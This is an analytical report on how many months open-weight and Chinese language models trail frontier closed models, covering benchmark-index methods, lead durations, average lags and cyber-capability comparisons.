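By the usual figures, open-weight models took 23 months to match GPT-3 and 16 to match GPT-4, so the lag fell by seven months. The true drop was probably larger, because the 23-month figure treats OPT-175B as the first match for GPT-3. Cottier later considered OPT-175B worse than GPT-3, and researchers had to apply for access to it. If GLM-130B was the first match, the lag fell by about ten months, and on Cottier's strictest definition it fell by more than 13.

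The lag after GPT-3 depended a good deal on what companies were willing to publish. Rethink Priorities counted nine GPT-3-like models that developers had built before OPT-175B, none of which had widely accessible weights. By 2024, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were routinely publishing the weights of strong models. As a result, an open-weight match for GPT-4 followed less than five months after Opus, whereas GLM-130B had appeared a year after Jurassic-1-Jumbo.

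### Leads since GPT-4

GPT-4 kept the top place on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, and no model since has come close. Epoch AI counted 17 later leaders up to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. The five longest of these leads were:

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| o1, OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini, OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
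| GPT-5, OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro, OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

A lead here is the time between a model's release and the release of the next model with a higher score. The method has several weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges.

It leaves out every model from before 2023, so it cannot show whether GPT-4's lead was longer than GPT-3's. Epoch AI thinks an earlier lead that long is unlikely, based on provisional and very uncertain scores. Cottier's dates suggest otherwise, since no competitor announced a model equal to GPT-3 during GPT-3's first 12 months. Both could be right, because OpenAI improved GPT-3 during that time, and under Epoch AI's definition a better version would have ended the original's lead.

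Epoch AI also doesn't require an improvement to be statistically significant, so even a tiny one changes the leader. GPT-5's lead ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores 0.48 points higher with an almost identical uncertainty interval. Without GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI expects that counting only significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

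The GPT-5 example points to a more basic problem with using leads to judge rivals, which is that a company often ends its own lead by releasing a better model. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading laboratories released a model every 213 days on average up to 2024, every 120 days in the next period, and every 51 days in the most recent one. These more frequent releases would have shortened the typical lead even if competitors had not become any faster.

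To compare later models with GPT-4 fairly, one can ask when another company first reached the same score, and when the first open-weight model did. The table applies that rule to the main OpenAI models that took the top place, using the central estimates in Epoch AI's tables:

| OpenAI's model | First rival to match it | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 356 days | Llama 3.1 405B, 497 days |
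| o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 130 days | DeepSeek-R1, 130 days |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98 days | Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version), 220 days |
| o3, April 2025 | Grok 4, 84 days | Kimi K2.5, 286 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days | Kimi K2.6, 256 days |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 56 days | None by mid-June 2026, after 187 days |

Grok 4 is from Elon Musk's xAI, and the Kimi models are from Moonshot, a Chinese start-up. Models without a score may have reached the same level sooner. Some of the matches are also close, and Grok 4 and o3, for example, have the same score.

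Closed rivals took almost three times as long to match GPT-4 as to match any later model in the table. The contrast is weaker for open-weight models, which took more than nine months to match o3, well over half as long as they took to match GPT-4.

The lag for o3 also depends on when the count starts. The first open-weight match came about 13 months after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. An announcement is the only starting point available for a model like Gopher, but OpenAI may have released a different version of o3 from the one it announced, so the shorter figure, counted from o3's release, is safer.

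GPT-4's lead lasted so long partly because the best models improved slowly in 2023 and early 2024. A year after GPT-4's release, Opus beat it by only one point. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. A given score therefore stays at the top for less time.

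The size of the initial lead does not explain the difference in lags. In July 2023, Claude 2 was about six points behind GPT-4. When OpenAI released o1, the best rival with a score was an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, roughly nine points behind, yet Google overtook o1 in just over three months.

Reasoning may have been easier to copy than a much larger training run. DeepSeek built R1 on its existing model, DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 in total, including V3's training. Going from an ordinary model to one close to o1 therefore added less than a fifth to the compute, whereas rivals trying to match GPT-4 in 2023 had no comparable shortcut.

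Leading companies may also hold their models back for less time than OpenAI held GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues compare the 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release with 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The Fable figure assumes that training ended in mid-February. If that is right, counting from the end of training instead of from release adds about seven months to the lags behind GPT-4 and less than four to those behind Fable.

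### Average lags in 2025 and 2026

Most recent figures for open-weight and Chinese models are averages over a period and not the time taken to match one model. They range from three months to ten:

| Models compared | Period | Average lag | What counts as catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months | Not being significantly worse |
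| Open-weight and closed, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Being better in at least 5% of resampled results |
| Open-weight and closed, ECI | January to May 2026 | 6 months | Having a higher central estimate |
| Chinese and US, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | Being within one point |
| Open-weight and closed, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months | Reaching the same score |
| Open-weight and closed, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months | Reaching the same score |

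Epoch AI's generous matching rule partly explains how the three-month average from October 2025 can be consistent with a 16-month lag for GPT-4, which falls within the period the average covers. The rule ignores differences that are not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Older leaders are easier to match this way because their scores have wide uncertainty intervals, which means a lead of a point or two is rarely significant.

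But that rule takes only about two months off GPT-4's lag. The way Epoch AI averaged the lags probably matters more. On a chart of scores over time, one line would show the best closed score so far and another the best open-weight score. Epoch AI measured the time between the two lines at each score and averaged the results. This works only for scores that both lines pass through, and the index has no closed model from before GPT-4. The average therefore seems to begin at GPT-4's score, with one very long lag at that score and many shorter ones above it.

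A rough calculation with the published scores supports this. Open-weight models reached scores between GPT-4's and about 145 three to four months after closed ones on average, even without the generous rule. They reached scores between the first LLaMA's and GPT-4's about ten months after GPT-4's release. Including that lower range would have made the average lag much longer.

The average also includes seven weeks with no measurable lag. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B as equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini. The average itself is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In points, the average gap was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14.

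Epoch AI used a different method to calculate the four-month average for 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly drew a random sample from all its benchmark results, in which some results could appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model had "plausibly caught up" with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

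So an open-weight model could count as level with a closed one even if there were only a 5% chance that it was better. That is reasonable for someone who needs to know how soon an open-weight model might be as capable as a closed one, such as a government planning for misuse. The six-month figure, which is based on central estimates, is more useful to a buyer who wants a model that is probably as good. Its method is also closer to the one behind the 16-month figure for GPT-4.

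The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, because the method changed. Epoch AI describes the later gap as slightly larger, but the increase, from 7 points to 8, is well within the uncertainty.

Chinese models had a longer average lag, seven months, although nearly all the leading ones are open-weight. This too has a lot to do with how the lag was calculated. Epoch AI measured it day by day, so the 14 months in which no Chinese model matched GPT-4 make up a large share of the average. The lag grew daily over that period, reaching its maximum of 14 months in May 2024. The minimum was four months. Epoch AI counted scores within one point of each other as equal.

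At the time of that analysis, no Chinese model had passed o3. According to the mid-2026 scores, Kimi K2.5 passed it on 27 January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release.

### Is the open-weight lag shrinking?

Two analyses from 2026 disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match an early leading closed model from each era. They conclude that the time has roughly halved with each era. In the reasoning era, they found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first version of o1. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

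The halving depends on three choices. The first era's figure relies on the doubtful finding that open-weight models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. The second era's figure is based on a May 2025 update of R1 as the first match for o1-preview, but on Epoch AI's index the original R1 had already passed o1-preview in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The third era's figure supports the halving much less if one replaces Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2, which did better on the same benchmarks.

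The other analysis covers 17 benchmarks and finds that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one, which gives about 110 measurements. The matches on Epoch AI's index fit this analysis better, at least until spring 2026. Matching o1-mini took 130 days, while matching o1, o3 and GPT-5 took 220, 286 and 256 days respectively.

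In the same analysis, the lag was four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight benchmarks whose questions are mostly private. A likely cause is that makers of open-weight models tune harder for public benchmarks. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month average may be too low. Another reason is that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than any public test can show.

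The private benchmarks may also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI's access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, could have helped its models reach the thresholds early. The private tests also differ from the public ones in subject and difficulty as well as secrecy. Still, open-weight models took about eight to ten months to match o3 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so the figure is not implausible.

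These averages don't include the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.5 Pro led the mid-2026 table with 161. If the scale has not shifted, the top score rose by about 13 points in under seven months, nearly twice the earlier pace. Open-weight models would have had to speed up just as much to stay four months behind.

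Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the present era. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because developers can prepare their models for public benchmarks.

### Lags in particular skills

The lag in cyber skills has attracted the most attention because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Several groups have measured it and found fairly similar results.

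Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag between open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

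The longer lag on network attacks suggests that open-weight models do worse on long tasks, much as clembench found for interactive tasks in 2024. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it has few simulated networks, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning as well as a lack of cyber skill. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so they may be slightly closer than its results indicate.

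In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 had matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a version of Epoch AI's index built for cyber skills. The research group Lyptus had found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measures how long a human would need for the tasks a model can do, and that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag equals one doubling, which implies that open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

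Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a wider range in May 2026, saying that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with a model Moonshot released ten weeks later, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, because a model can match a rival on general benchmarks and be months behind at hacking.

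The lag is similar in at least one very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of this skill. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.
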